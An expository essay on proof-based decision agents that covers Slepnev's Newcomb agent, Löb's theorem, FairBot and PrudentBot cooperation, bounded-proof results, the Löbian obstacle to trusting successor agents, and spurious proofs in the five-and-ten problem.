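A commenter worried that the two programs would call each other forever. They would if agent() ran world(), but agent() only reads the code and checks proofs. There are finitely many strings of at most N symbols, so the search ends. Slepnev had not said what the agent returns if it finds no proof of the right form. When asked, he suggested zero or a random action, though a random action would make the program nondeterministic.

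### A run on Newcomb's problem

Assume agent()==1. The test agent()==2 then fails in both places, so box2 holds 1,000,000 and the last line adds nothing to it. This proves "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000". Now assume agent()==2. The test succeeds in both places, so box2 holds 0 and the last line adds 1,000. This proves "agent()==2 implies world()==1000".

Each derivation uses only the fact that the expression agent() stands for the same number both times, not any details of agent()'s code. If N is large enough, the search finds both theorems. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

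The run goes as described only if the agent restricts itself to actions 1 and 2, because world() returns 1000000 for any output other than 2. Without that restriction, "agent()==7 implies world()==1000000" is just as easy to prove and would tie for the largest U.

Another commenter asked why the agent needs proofs. It could replace every call to agent() with 1, then with 2, and see which version of world() pays more. Slepnev admitted that his algorithm adds little to this method when the calls are easy to identify. The two methods can give different answers in a variant from *Controlling Constant Programs*, where the prediction comes from agent2(), a program that returns the same value as agent() but otherwise looks nothing like it. If you replace only agent(), the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, as it does to a causal decision theorist. An agent that can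 prove agent2()==agent() can again prove the original two theorems. But it must find that extra proof within the limit, which may be much harder than anything in the original problem.

### Slepnev's justification

One of the two theorems is about an action the agent does not take. Slepnev argued that the theorem with the largest U must still be accurate, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it. He added that the agent cannot derive a contradiction from assuming it takes some other action. If it could, it could also derive an arbitrarily high utility for that action and would then take it, which "would prove the Peano axioms inconsistent or something".

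This is the right idea, but "or something" leaves the reader to identify the contradiction and explain why the agent would derive the very high utility before its search ends. Slepnev had put a length limit on the search, but his justification doesn't account for it. He also described most of the agent's theorems as based on false premises. A commenter objected that the agent never relies on a false premise, since proving "if P then Q" does not assert P. Each of these complaints is about a specific step, so the justification was already a precise informal argument, though unfinished.

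### The proof in steps

A commenter spelled out the missing argument. In the version below, S is the agent's formal system, and "finds" means the agent finds a proof of at most N symbols. Each assumption appears where the proof first uses it.

1. The agent finds "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000". *Assumption: N is large enough for these two proofs.*
2. Let x be the action that the agent returns, and y the other action. *Assumption: 1 and 2 are the only actions it considers.*
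3. Let Ux be the largest utility that the agent finds for x, and Uy the largest that it finds for y. The agent returns the action with the largest utility, so Ux is at least as large as Uy.
4. The agent finds only one utility for x. S can prove agent()==x, so if the agent found two utilities, S would prove that world() returns two different numbers. *Assumption: S is consistent.*
5. The agent finds only one utility for y. If it found two, S would prove that agent()==y implies a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, including that world() returns some number larger than Ux. The agent would find this as well, and Uy would be larger than Ux, contrary to step 3. *Assumption: N is large enough for this derived proof.*
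6. The agent therefore finds only the two implications in step 1.
7. Since 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, the agent returns 1.

Step 4 fills a gap in the original comment, which relied on agent()==x being true. A consistent system need not prove every true statement, but Peano arithmetic can prove this one because it can retrace any finite computation step by step, and the agent's run is finite. The proof therefore needs only consistency, not soundness.

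The commenter also wrote "provable" where the version above has "finds", which makes step 6 false. Once the agent has returned 1, S can prove that agent() does not return 2 by following the steps of the run. It can then prove "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000", or the same statement with any other payoff. But the agent can't have found such a proof. If one had fitted into N symbols, the agent would have found a payoff of 5,000,000 for action 2 and would not have returned 1 for a payoff of 1,000,000.

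Step 5 assumes that the proof combining two earlier proofs fits within the length limit. If the agent finds two different utilities for y, with proofs that each nearly reach the limit, the combined proof will be about twice as long, so the agent will miss it and step 5 will fail. We can still show that the agent returns 1 without using steps 5 and 6. Suppose it returned 2. By step 4, the only utility it could have found for action 2 is the true payoff of 1,000. But it also found 1,000,000 for action 1, so it would have returned 1. The agent therefore returns 1 as long as S is consistent and N is large enough for the easy proofs. We need steps 5 and 6 only to show that the agent finds no second utility for the action it rejects.

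Like the proof about the two identical programs, this one is ordinary mathematics in numbered sentences. To turn it into a formal proof, someone would have to define proofs, their lengths and the agent's code inside a formal system where we can assume S is consistent. If S is Peano arithmetic, that system could be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

### Why the agent cannot use this proof

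The agent searches all short proofs but cannot find this one, because the proof assumes that S is consistent. Let Con(S) be the arithmetical statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove Con(S) unless S is inconsistent.

The proof of the theorem starts from a sentence G that S proves equivalent to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it could check that proof and would also prove "S proves G", which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore does not prove G. S can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves "if Con(S), then G". A consistent S therefore cannot prove Con(S), because it would then also prove G.

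Slepnev's agent shows why S would be inconsistent if it had a short proof of Con(S). With that proof, S could prove agent()==1 by the argument about the agent. S could then prove that agent() does not return 2 and, in one more line, that "agent()==2 implies world()==2000000". The agent would find that line and return 2. S could also prove that this run returns 2, so it would prove both agent()==1 and agent()==2. Only a proof of a still larger utility for action 1 could stop the agent from returning 2. In that case S would again be inconsistent, because it would have proved two different payoffs for action 1 and also that the agent takes action 1.

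A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* stated the general result that if an agent proves it will take an action, and has enough room left to extend the proof a little, it does not take that action. The commenter added that an outside reasoner with more understanding could prove what the agent will do.

The two reasoners differ less than they may seem to. For any particular N, S can retrace the agent's run and so prove that the agent returns 1, but that proof is too long for the agent to find. S lacks a single proof that covers every sufficiently large N. If it had one, applying it to a particular N would take only a few more symbols, and the agent would find the resulting proof.

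*Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, a post from October 2010, describes an agent that can prove its action equals one of the available constants but cannot prove which one. To act, the agent needs an instruction it can carry out, such as "return 1", rather than "return whatever agent() returns", which doesn't specify an action. It finds such an instruction by comparing utilities.

The same obstacle appeared when a commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* tried to extend the method to a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. If each of two agents can prove that they will both cooperate or both defect, each can then prove that cooperating yields, say, 5 and defecting yields 2. The commenter concluded that both will cooperate, and wanted the agents to follow this reasoning themselves. Slepnev replied that proving the agent's choice requires ruling out that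 it will find another proof with a higher payoff, which "amounts to the agent assuming the consistency of its own proof checker". Without that assumption, the agent can't rule out finding a proof of "if I defect, I get 42".

The commenters then discussed another program, which cooperates if it finds any proof that cooperating yields more, and otherwise defects. To show that this program cooperates, it is enough to show that such a proof exists within its search, whereas with Slepnev's agent one must also show that the search contains no proof of a higher payoff. Slepnev agreed that the new program would probably work, through the kind of self-referential reasoning associated with Löb's theorem. But he did not count it as utility maximization, because a proof in favour of cooperating makes it cooperate, while a proof in favour of defecting has no effect. The commenter who defended the program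 replied that it would still defect if defecting were provably better, because a consistent system could not also prove that cooperating was better.

### Three axioms and a contradiction

The commenter who tried to formalize Newcomb's problem used three axioms, with A for the agent's action and W for the payoff. Action 2 earns the million in this version, unlike in Slepnev's.

- **Axiom 1.** A = 1 or A = 2.
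- **Axiom 2.** Either A = 1 and W = 1,000, or A = 2 and W = 1,000,000.
- **Axiom 3.** If A = a implies W = w, A = b implies W = v, and w is greater than v, then A is not b.

Axiom 2 yields the two implications. A is not 1 by axiom 3, so it must be 2 by axiom 1. The commenter saw no contradiction, since the system never proves that A = 1.

A critic derived a contradiction by the same steps as in the example with two identical programs. Once the axioms refute A = 1, A = 1 implies W = 1,000,000,000, and axiom 3 then rules out action 2 as well. The first version of the critic's reply used W = 0. The commenter correctly objected that this would only confirm that A is not 1, so the critic changed the value to a billion. Both had mixed up the two actions along the way, and the numbered lines made these mistakes easy to find.

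The commenter asked why an agent should not know that it maximizes utility. The critic answered that the agent can know this, but cannot use the knowledge while working out how the outcome depends on its choice.

Slepnev's program shows how this is possible. S has access to the agent's code, including its rule for choosing. But that rule compares only the utilities that the search has found, while axiom 3 applies to every true implication. When A = 2, "A = 1 implies W = 1,000,000,000" is true, so axiom 3 applies to it. The program ignores it unless it finds a proof. To predict the program's choice from its rule, S would have to prove that the search finds nothing better for the rejected action, which would require proving its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out if S is consistent, so the agent can't predict its choice this way and avoids the contradiction.

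One of the commenter's two suggested repairs was to apply axiom 3 to a separate symbol for the agent's final decision. But the payoff ought to depend on the final decision too, and the commenter conceded that the result seemed conceptually wrong.

The other approach was to let a variable X range over all possible agents. With Slepnev's numbering restored, any agent that decides on 1 receives 1,000,000 and any agent that decides on 2 receives 1,000. The agent finds the best X and copies its decision. It can now prove that its own decision is 1, apparently without contradiction, because some agents choose 1 and others choose 2, so neither implication is vacuously true. The drawback is that someone has to specify how the payoff depends on X, which the agent was supposed to work out itself. In the variant with agent2(), if that person lets the choice vary with X but keeps the prediction fixed,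 the agent will take both boxes.

### How far the result reaches

Readers had to assume some probabilities before they could calculate what Wei Dai's algorithm would choose. They can establish what Slepnev's agent returns from the text of two programs and a number N. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a listed assumption or find a faulty step. A reader can also accept the proof but deny that world() is a good model of Newcomb's problem, which is a separate dispute.

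Part of the proof applies to every world program. By the reasoning in step 4, the agent always gets the utility it finds for its chosen action, so it does at least as well as the highest utility it has found. Another program might still do better. Slepnev agreed that a world() that inspects the agent's code or measures its running time can single out his agent for punishment, and that no agent() can do well in every such world.

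Slepnev described the algorithm as something a programmer could implement in any ordinary language, which is true, but it would take far too long to finish. With an alphabet of 30 symbols there are more than 10<sup>147</sup> strings of length 100, and a full derivation of even an easy theorem would be longer than 100 symbols. When a commenter doubted that the search could handle even toy problems, Slepnev called it "completely impractical". He suggested that a more realistic agent would accept proofs from elsewhere, for example by reading books on game theory.

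An agent in a complicated world may find no useful proof. One commenter proposed letting it prove statements of the form "X and agent()==A imply world()==U", where X is an unproved assumption, and giving more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false". This is about as short as an assumption can be, and it would let the agent prove any utility for any action.

The proof also does not establish what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the search finds "agent()==1 implies world()==5" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000". A commenter observed that the agent will then return 2 and get 1,000, but that nothing in the argument shows it would have got 5 by returning 1. The commenter thought that claim has no clear meaning outside the algorithm. The same is true of the claim that the agent would have got $1,000 by taking both boxes in Newcomb's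 problem. Step 4 covers only the action the agent takes, which is why spurious proofs can mislead some other proof-based agents.

AlephNeil, whose LessWrong comments are collected in *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*, suggested two ways to separate sensible conditionals about untaken actions from silly ones. Under one, a conditional is silly if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its premise or prove its conclusion outright. Slepnev answered that he could rig the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A proof that the agent behaves correctly would then depend on the order in which the agent lists proofs, and he knew of no formal way to reason about that order.

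The other proposal was to accept a conditional if it can be proved without knowing the agent's code. Both theorems in the original Newcomb run pass this test. AlephNeil suspected that some sensible conditionals would fail it, and Slepnev noted that an agent does not always receive a world program that marks the agent's copies. In the version with agent2(), the agent has to study its own code to discover that the predictor will match its choice, so the conditionals it needs there fail the test.

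## Where has formal proof corrected careful informal reasoning?

One program in the comments under Slepnev's post cooperates as soon as it finds a proof that cooperating is better. Slepnev thought it would probably work, based on Löb-style reasoning. Löb's theorem is about formal systems that can refer to their own proofs, and it determines what a program does when it searches for proofs about itself. Careful people often get the behavior of such programs wrong, sometimes with arguments that look complete.

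### A program that searches for a proof about itself

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev gave LessWrong readers two puzzles. In the easier one, a program A has access to its own source code and searches all proofs up to an enormous length for a proof that A returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. Readers had to work out what A returns.

Both answers seem to fit the code. If A returns 1, it found a proof that it would, and the proof was right. If A returns 0, it found no proof within the limit that it returns 1, which is consistent because it doesn't. One reader compared the puzzle to "this statement is true", which we can call true or false without contradicting ourselves.

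Several readers answered 0, two of them because of a regress. These two argued that A must work out whether it will return 1 before it can return 1, which requires working out the same thing again, and so on until it reaches the limit. Slepnev replied that A only checks candidate proofs and doesn't work anything out in this sense. The regress shows at most that A won't find one particular proof, and there may be others.

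Another reader gave a more careful argument, ending in "Q.E.D." If someone can prove that A returns 1, then A returns 1, by the definition of proof. But this is true of every program, so it can't help show that A in particular returns 1. The rest of A's code, which returns 0 after a failed search, can't help either. The reader concluded that nothing about A can show that it returns 1, so no proof exists and A returns 0.

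This argument is precise enough that we can find the step that fails. The statement "if the formal system proves that the program returns 1, then the program returns 1" may be true of every program, but the system can't prove it of every program. The system can prove it of A because A's code contains an instruction to return 1 if the search succeeds. Slepnev pointed out this difference, and Löb's theorem shows why it matters.

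A reader, Tim Tyler, objected that the answer depends on how A checks proofs. The reply was that the formal system alone determines which strings up to a given length are valid proofs. But Slepnev hadn't specified the system, and another commenter noted that a perverse notation could make every proof about the number 1 too long to find. Later theorems had to state conditions that exclude such systems.

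### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let □P be the arithmetical statement that S proves P. Löb's theorem, as stated in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), is that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

According to the theorem, S can prove □P → P only for statements P that S already proves. This is surprising because □P → P seems modest. It means "if S proves P, then P is true", which anyone who trusts S will accept for every P.

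The proof needs three facts about S:

- If S proves X, then S proves □X, because S can check any finite proof.
- S proves that if □(X → Y) and □X hold, then □Y holds, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Y.
- S proves □X → □□X, because it can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact for itself.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, a standard result that lets a sentence refer to itself. The lemma supplies a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if S proves L, then P". Now suppose that S proves □P → P. Then S also proves each of these lines:

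1. L ↔ (□L → P). This is how we chose L.
2. □L → □(□L → P). Joining a proof of L to the proof of line 1 gives a proof of □L → P.
3. □L → (□□L → □P). This applies the joining rule to line 2.
4. □L → □□L. This is the third fact.
5. □L → □P. This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P. This combines line 5 with the assumption □P → P.
7. L. By line 1, line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. □L. S has proved L and can check that proof.
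9. P. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

We can solve the puzzle by first removing the length limit, so that A keeps searching until it finds a proof that it returns 1. Let P be the statement "A returns 1". S can prove from A's code that if there is a proof of P, A will find it and return 1. That is, S proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, S proves P, so A finds the proof and returns 1.

A program whose only instruction is "return 0" shows what went wrong in the "Q.E.D." argument. If S is consistent, it can't prove that this program returns 1, so the statement "if S proves that this program returns 1, then it returns 1" is true. But S can't prove that statement, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that the program returns 1. S can prove the corresponding statement about A because of the instruction in A's code.

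A reader asked why the same method doesn't prove that 2 = 3, since L exists whatever P is. The method also needs a proof of □P → P. When P is "2 = 3", □P → P is equivalent to the consistency of S, which S cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. The reader's argument for this step assumed that S never proves anything false. Slepnev called this "a very common mistake".

### How readers checked the proof

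Slepnev had studied the subject for four days when he posted the puzzles. He wrote that his proof was "probably wrong or incomplete" and hoped that someone else would find the correct answers. The proof followed Löb's but put a length limit on each use of "proves". These limits form a fast-growing sequence, n1 to n6, all smaller than the program's search limit.

Readers went through the proof step by step. Wei Dai asked whether the six numbers could stay below the search limit, and Slepnev admitted he had only a very rough argument for this. Wei Dai also got stuck on the first line, because the textbook diagonal lemma produces a formula and the proof needed a piece of code. The answer was that a program can contain a description of its own text, a technique called quining. Another reader noticed that the lemma alone doesn't limit the length of the self-referential sentence but that quining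 keeps it short, and judged that the proof "seems legit". A third thought n1 had to cover the running time of the self-referential code, but it only has to cover the length of the proof.

At Nesov's request, Slepnev reposted the proofs on the LessWrong wiki. There, in *AI cooperation in practice*, Cousin it sets them out in twelve numbered lines. The conclusion assumes that the proof checker proves only true statements, which is more than the result needs. If the proof fits within the search limit, A will find it, and A's code then makes it return 1 whether or not S is sound elsewhere.

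In the thread where the checking took place, one participant complained that readers had upvoted mistaken criticisms, even after they had been refuted, and had given correct replies fewer votes. The participant later noted that voting had mostly corrected the problem. Slepnev had wanted to make the same complaint but kept quiet because he thought he might be biased. Numbered lines helped more than votes did, because readers could say exactly where they got stuck.

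### Why it is hard to prove that a search failed

The program on the wiki runs more searches than the one in the original puzzle. It looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. A reader asked why the same argument couldn't show that it returns 2. S would have to prove "if S proves that the program returns 2, then it returns 2". But the program reaches its second search only if the first fails, so S would also have to prove that it has no proof of "the program returns 1". That would amount to proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

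Another commenter replied that the first search is finite, so S can prove that it failed by checking every candidate. That is correct, but Slepnev pointed out that the length of that proof grows exponentially with the search limit. He said he would be "amazed" if S had a proof shorter than the limit showing that S has no short contradictions.

The same difficulty undermined Nesov's attempt to generalize the method. He proposed that a player list the possible outcomes of a game from best to worst for itself and, for each in turn, search for a proof that both players will bring it about. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would first look for a proof that it defects while its opponent cooperates, and only then for a proof that both cooperate. A reader objected that the code would no longer guarantee that a proof of mutual cooperation leads to cooperation, since the first search might have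 succeeded. Nesov added a warning to his comment that the method was "not obviously possible". Someone suggested giving the second search the extra axiom that the first had failed.

### Two FairBots

Slepnev's harder puzzle has two programs, A and B, that can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof that A and B return the same value. It returns 1, which stands for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, if it finds one, and 0 otherwise. He intended this to formalize Yudkowsky's strategy of cooperating if and only if you expect your opponent to cooperate if and only if you do. The proof of the first result only needs "proves" changed to "both programs' systems prove". If both systems prove that the outputs match, both programs return 1 and the outputs do match, so Löb's argument still works.

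Barasz and colleagues study a simpler program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. What happens when FairBot plays another FairBot?

The two programs cooperate, although it seems that they should both defect. Each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate and neither is told to go first, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had heard this question in his presence and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. Some predicted cooperation, but only because it would be better for both programs, which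 is not a valid reason. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that mathematical training is not enough to prevent the mistake.

Two FairBots in fact cooperate with each other, even if their source code differs. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. □B → A and □A → B, by reading the two programs.
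2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), by combining lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The regress would occur if each program ran the other, but FairBot searches for a proof instead. The proof above doesn't require running either search to its end. It uses only the fact that each program would cooperate if it found a certain proof.

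Barasz and colleagues explain that mutual cooperation and mutual defection aren't symmetrical for FairBot, because it acts on proofs of cooperation and ignores proofs of defection. The reversed program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It sounds more generous than FairBot, but with large enough search limits two copies of it defect against each other. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

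FairBot needs a sound proof system only for its protection against exploitation, not for cooperation. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem, then assumes the system is sound to conclude that both programs cooperate. The assumption is unnecessary for this step, because once the system proves that they cooperate, each program finds the proof and cooperates as its code specifies.

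### The earlier academic work

Economists had already studied programs that read each other's code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) dates R. Preston McAfee's work on them to 1984 and J. V. Howard's to 1988. McAfee and Howard both described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs in which neither player can do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of this program form such an equilibrium, because if one player replaces their copy, the other copy defects.

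LessWrong contributors worked out the same idea without knowing of these papers. At least two of them searched the literature and found nothing because they used the wrong keywords. One later came across some of the papers while looking for something else.

When programs decide whether to cooperate by comparing source code, the decision is easy to check but cooperation is fragile. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gave the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule but defect against each other. FairBots avoid this problem and can even use different formal systems, provided that Löb's argument works in some common system, each FairBot's system proves everything the common system proves, and the common system can prove that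 they do.

### Agents as formulas

A proof about real programs has to track the length of every proof involved. Barasz and colleagues avoided this by replacing programs with formulas of arithmetic. Each agent is a formula with one free variable, which stands for the opponent's code. The agent cooperates if the formula is true of that opponent and defects otherwise. Its proof searches have no length limit, so nobody could run these agents as programs. Barasz and colleagues call the replacement a "bait-and-switch" and defend it on the grounds that versions with limited proof length exist.

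The paper's main results cover modal agents, which base their actions entirely on which statements about their opponents are provable. These statements can be about how the opponent treats the agent itself or how it treats certain simpler modal agents. The formulas of any two modal agents determine what they do against each other, and a computer can work out the answer. Two of the co-authors wrote a program that did this and checked the paper's results.

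FairBot has a weakness that this framework helped to repair. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect without losing anything. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if two conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

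To recognize FairBot as a suitable partner, PrudentBot needs PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot unless Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would contradict DefectBot's code, but only a system that assumes the consistency of Peano arithmetic can rule it out. The problem is again to prove that a search failed, and the consistency axiom serves the same purpose as the extra axiom suggested for Nesov's method. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

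Barasz and colleagues prove that something like PrudentBot's test against a third party is necessary, although the test looks ad hoc. Suppose a modal agent X bases its choice only on what is provable about how its opponent acts toward X, and Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X therefore can't distinguish between the two opponents and must cooperate with both.

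The paper also makes one claim without proving it: every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with some sufficiently slow variants of FairBot. According to a footnote, the proof had grown too long for the section. The footnote lists the steps an interested reader should take, which is only an outline compared with the treatment of the paper's other theorems.

### Limits on proof length

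Critch gave a proof for programs with limited searches. Here □ₖP means "S proves P in at most k characters", and FairBotₖ is the FairBot that searches proofs of up to k characters. His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose S proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof in S of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. Then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

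The theorem has conditions that the unlimited version lacks. S must be able to represent computable functions, write a number k in roughly as many symbols as k has digits, and use abbreviations. The limit f(k) must also grow fast enough to eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c, where E(n) is a bound on the length of a proof that some n-character proof exists.

These conditions explain how the proof of cooperation can fit within the search limit. A single proof in S covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number into the proof, which takes about log k symbols. A limit of 10<sup>100</sup> has only 101 digits, so the proof can be far shorter than the limit. Someone who imagines each FairBot retracing the other's search expects the proof to be longer than the limit.

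Critch then extended the result to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent does, and must add an allowance to its search limit that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of that length is enough. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E to be proportional to n for real theorem provers, but he did not prove it. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the limits must be.

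These programs are therefore as impractical as Slepnev's proof-based agent. In the 2010 thread, a reader estimated that a home computer could check all proofs up to about 50 symbols long, a worldwide effort about 100, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. Slepnev had guessed that the proof his programs needed would take about 10,000 symbols.

### Machine-checked results in 2026

Language model researchers have since taken up program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, evaluates language models using games between programs that read each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues did the most detailed recent work on proofs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). They wrote the version of the theory with limited proof lengths in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks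 every step.

They also settled a problem that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022, which is what happens when FairBot meets the reversed program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Both programs have the same search limit. The argument uses a symmetry between the two actions:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
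2. The same swap turns FairBot into the reversed program, and the reversed program into FairBot.
3. Swapping everything therefore gives the same match with the players' places exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions.
4. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent does too, and the system is sound.

FairBot therefore defects and its opponent cooperates, whatever the limit. Although FairBot never loses to a defector, here it exploits a cooperator. The first step needs a formal system that treats the two actions alike, so Duclaux and colleagues designed one in which the actions stand for 0 and 1 without specifying which is which. They claim the result only for that system.

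They also report that Löb's theorem refutes one of the examples in the 2022 paper. Critch had proved the bounded version of the theorem himself, so even an expert's worked example can turn out to be wrong when someone derives the outcome.

Language-model agents wrote most of the formalization, which is about 159,000 lines long. The Lean kernel checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, so this doesn't make the theorems less reliable. Readers still have to trust the kernel and an existing library of logic, and judge whether ten basic definitions, including those of a program and the length of a proof, capture the intended concepts.

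For some pairs of programs, even this work gives only a conditional answer. Suppose a program defects against one named opponent and cooperates with everyone else. It will cooperate with FairBot, but only because its search for a match with the named opponent fails. FairBot must prove that failure within its own limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would let the system prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n. Whether this is possible is, as far as they know, an open question, and it is close to the one Slepnev and his readers reached in 2010. They prove the outcome in each case and, by an explicit convention, report the one in which FairBot finds no proof.

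### The obstacle to self-trust

FairBots can cooperate because S proves □P → P when P is a statement about their cooperation. S can't prove this for most other statements, which is a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if the formal system S proves that the action is safe. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that uses S and follows the same rule.

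1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then S proves that b is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that if the successor takes b, then b is safe.
3. The natural way to get from the first statement to the second is to prove "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if it already proves that b is safe.

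The agent can therefore approve actions it has already checked. But an agent usually builds a successor to handle situations it hasn't worked through itself. Adding a general rule to S that whatever S proves is true would not help. The new system would need the same kind of rule about its own proofs, and if it had one that covered every statement, it would prove 0 = 1.

Critch illustrates the point with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If our system could prove the plausible sentence "if our system proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis were false, the system would then have proved something false. FairBot is different because a proof that it cooperates makes it cooperate. Proving that an action is safe has no effect on whether it is safe.

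An agent can get round the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor does. If the agent's system includes the axiom that everything S proves is true, the agent can approve a successor that uses S. That successor can then approve only a successor with a weaker system still, so an agent that starts ten levels up can approve only ten generations.

Limiting the length of proofs changes the problem but doesn't remove it. For any fixed limit n, S can prove that if it proves P within n symbols, then P is true. If such a proof exists, S can repeat it. If not, S can check every string up to that length and confirm that none proves P. But an agent that proves it this way has already done its successor's search. Critch's theorem rules out a general shortcut because, under his conditions, a single proof of trust covering all limits would already prove the claims themselves for all large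 limits. The setting of Duclaux and colleagues also has no stronger system to move to, only a larger search limit.

Someone who reasons about programs from outside, in Lean, can assume that the programs' proof system is sound. An agent assessing its successor lacks this outside position unless its own proof system is stronger than the successor's. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved, does not require proof and lets an agent expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

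## Can a valid proof lead an agent to the wrong choice?

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof that they will cooperate makes them do so. The same mechanism can lead an agent to the wrong choice. A program that chooses by searching for proofs can find a valid proof that the better option yields less, choose the worse option as a result, and thereby make the proved statement true.

### Five dollars or ten

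*Embedded Agency* demonstrates this with a very easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The universe program U() returns 10 if the agent program A() returns 10, and 5 if A() returns 5. A() spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

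If the search goes on for long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though the search looks certain to fail because $10 is more than $5. Let S be the formal system the agent uses, and let P be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0".

1. Suppose S proves P. Then the agent finds a proof of a sentence with x greater than y.
2. By its code, the agent returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
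4. The agent does not return 10, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true as a material conditional, and the second half of P is true as well.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if S proves P, then P is true. They use only the text of the two programs, so S can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and returns 5.

Every step of the proof is correct, and S is consistent. S also proves the obvious sentence "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the text of U(). Together, the two conditionals imply that the agent does not take the $10, which is true.

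Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, and it can prove this because it rejects the $10. A longer search doesn't help, since it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10, as long as its search can reach the easy proofs. It compares all the payoffs it has found, including 10 for taking the $10. The agent in *Embedded Agency* ignores that proof because it acts only on proofs in favour of the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this one-sided design is slightly unfair. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions pay and then takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10.

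But suppose somebody replaces U() with a program that returns the same values after a long and obscure calculation. The spurious proof may well be shorter then, because it can skip the calculation that the straightforward proof has to work through.

### Earlier versions in words

Gary Drescher described a related difficulty in August 2009, in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His agent can take any of the actions A1, A2 and so on, and each action is worth the number in its name. The agent first considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. It then considers A6, which is worth 6, and overvalues it by reasoning: "Suppose I choose A6. I maximize utility, and I know that another action is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7."

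The inference is valid, and Drescher blamed the false supposition. To reason about A6 without contradiction, an agent has to set aside something it knows. It concludes that A6 is worth at least 7 if it sets aside the value of A6, but gets the correct answer of 6 if it instead sets aside the fact that it maximizes utility.

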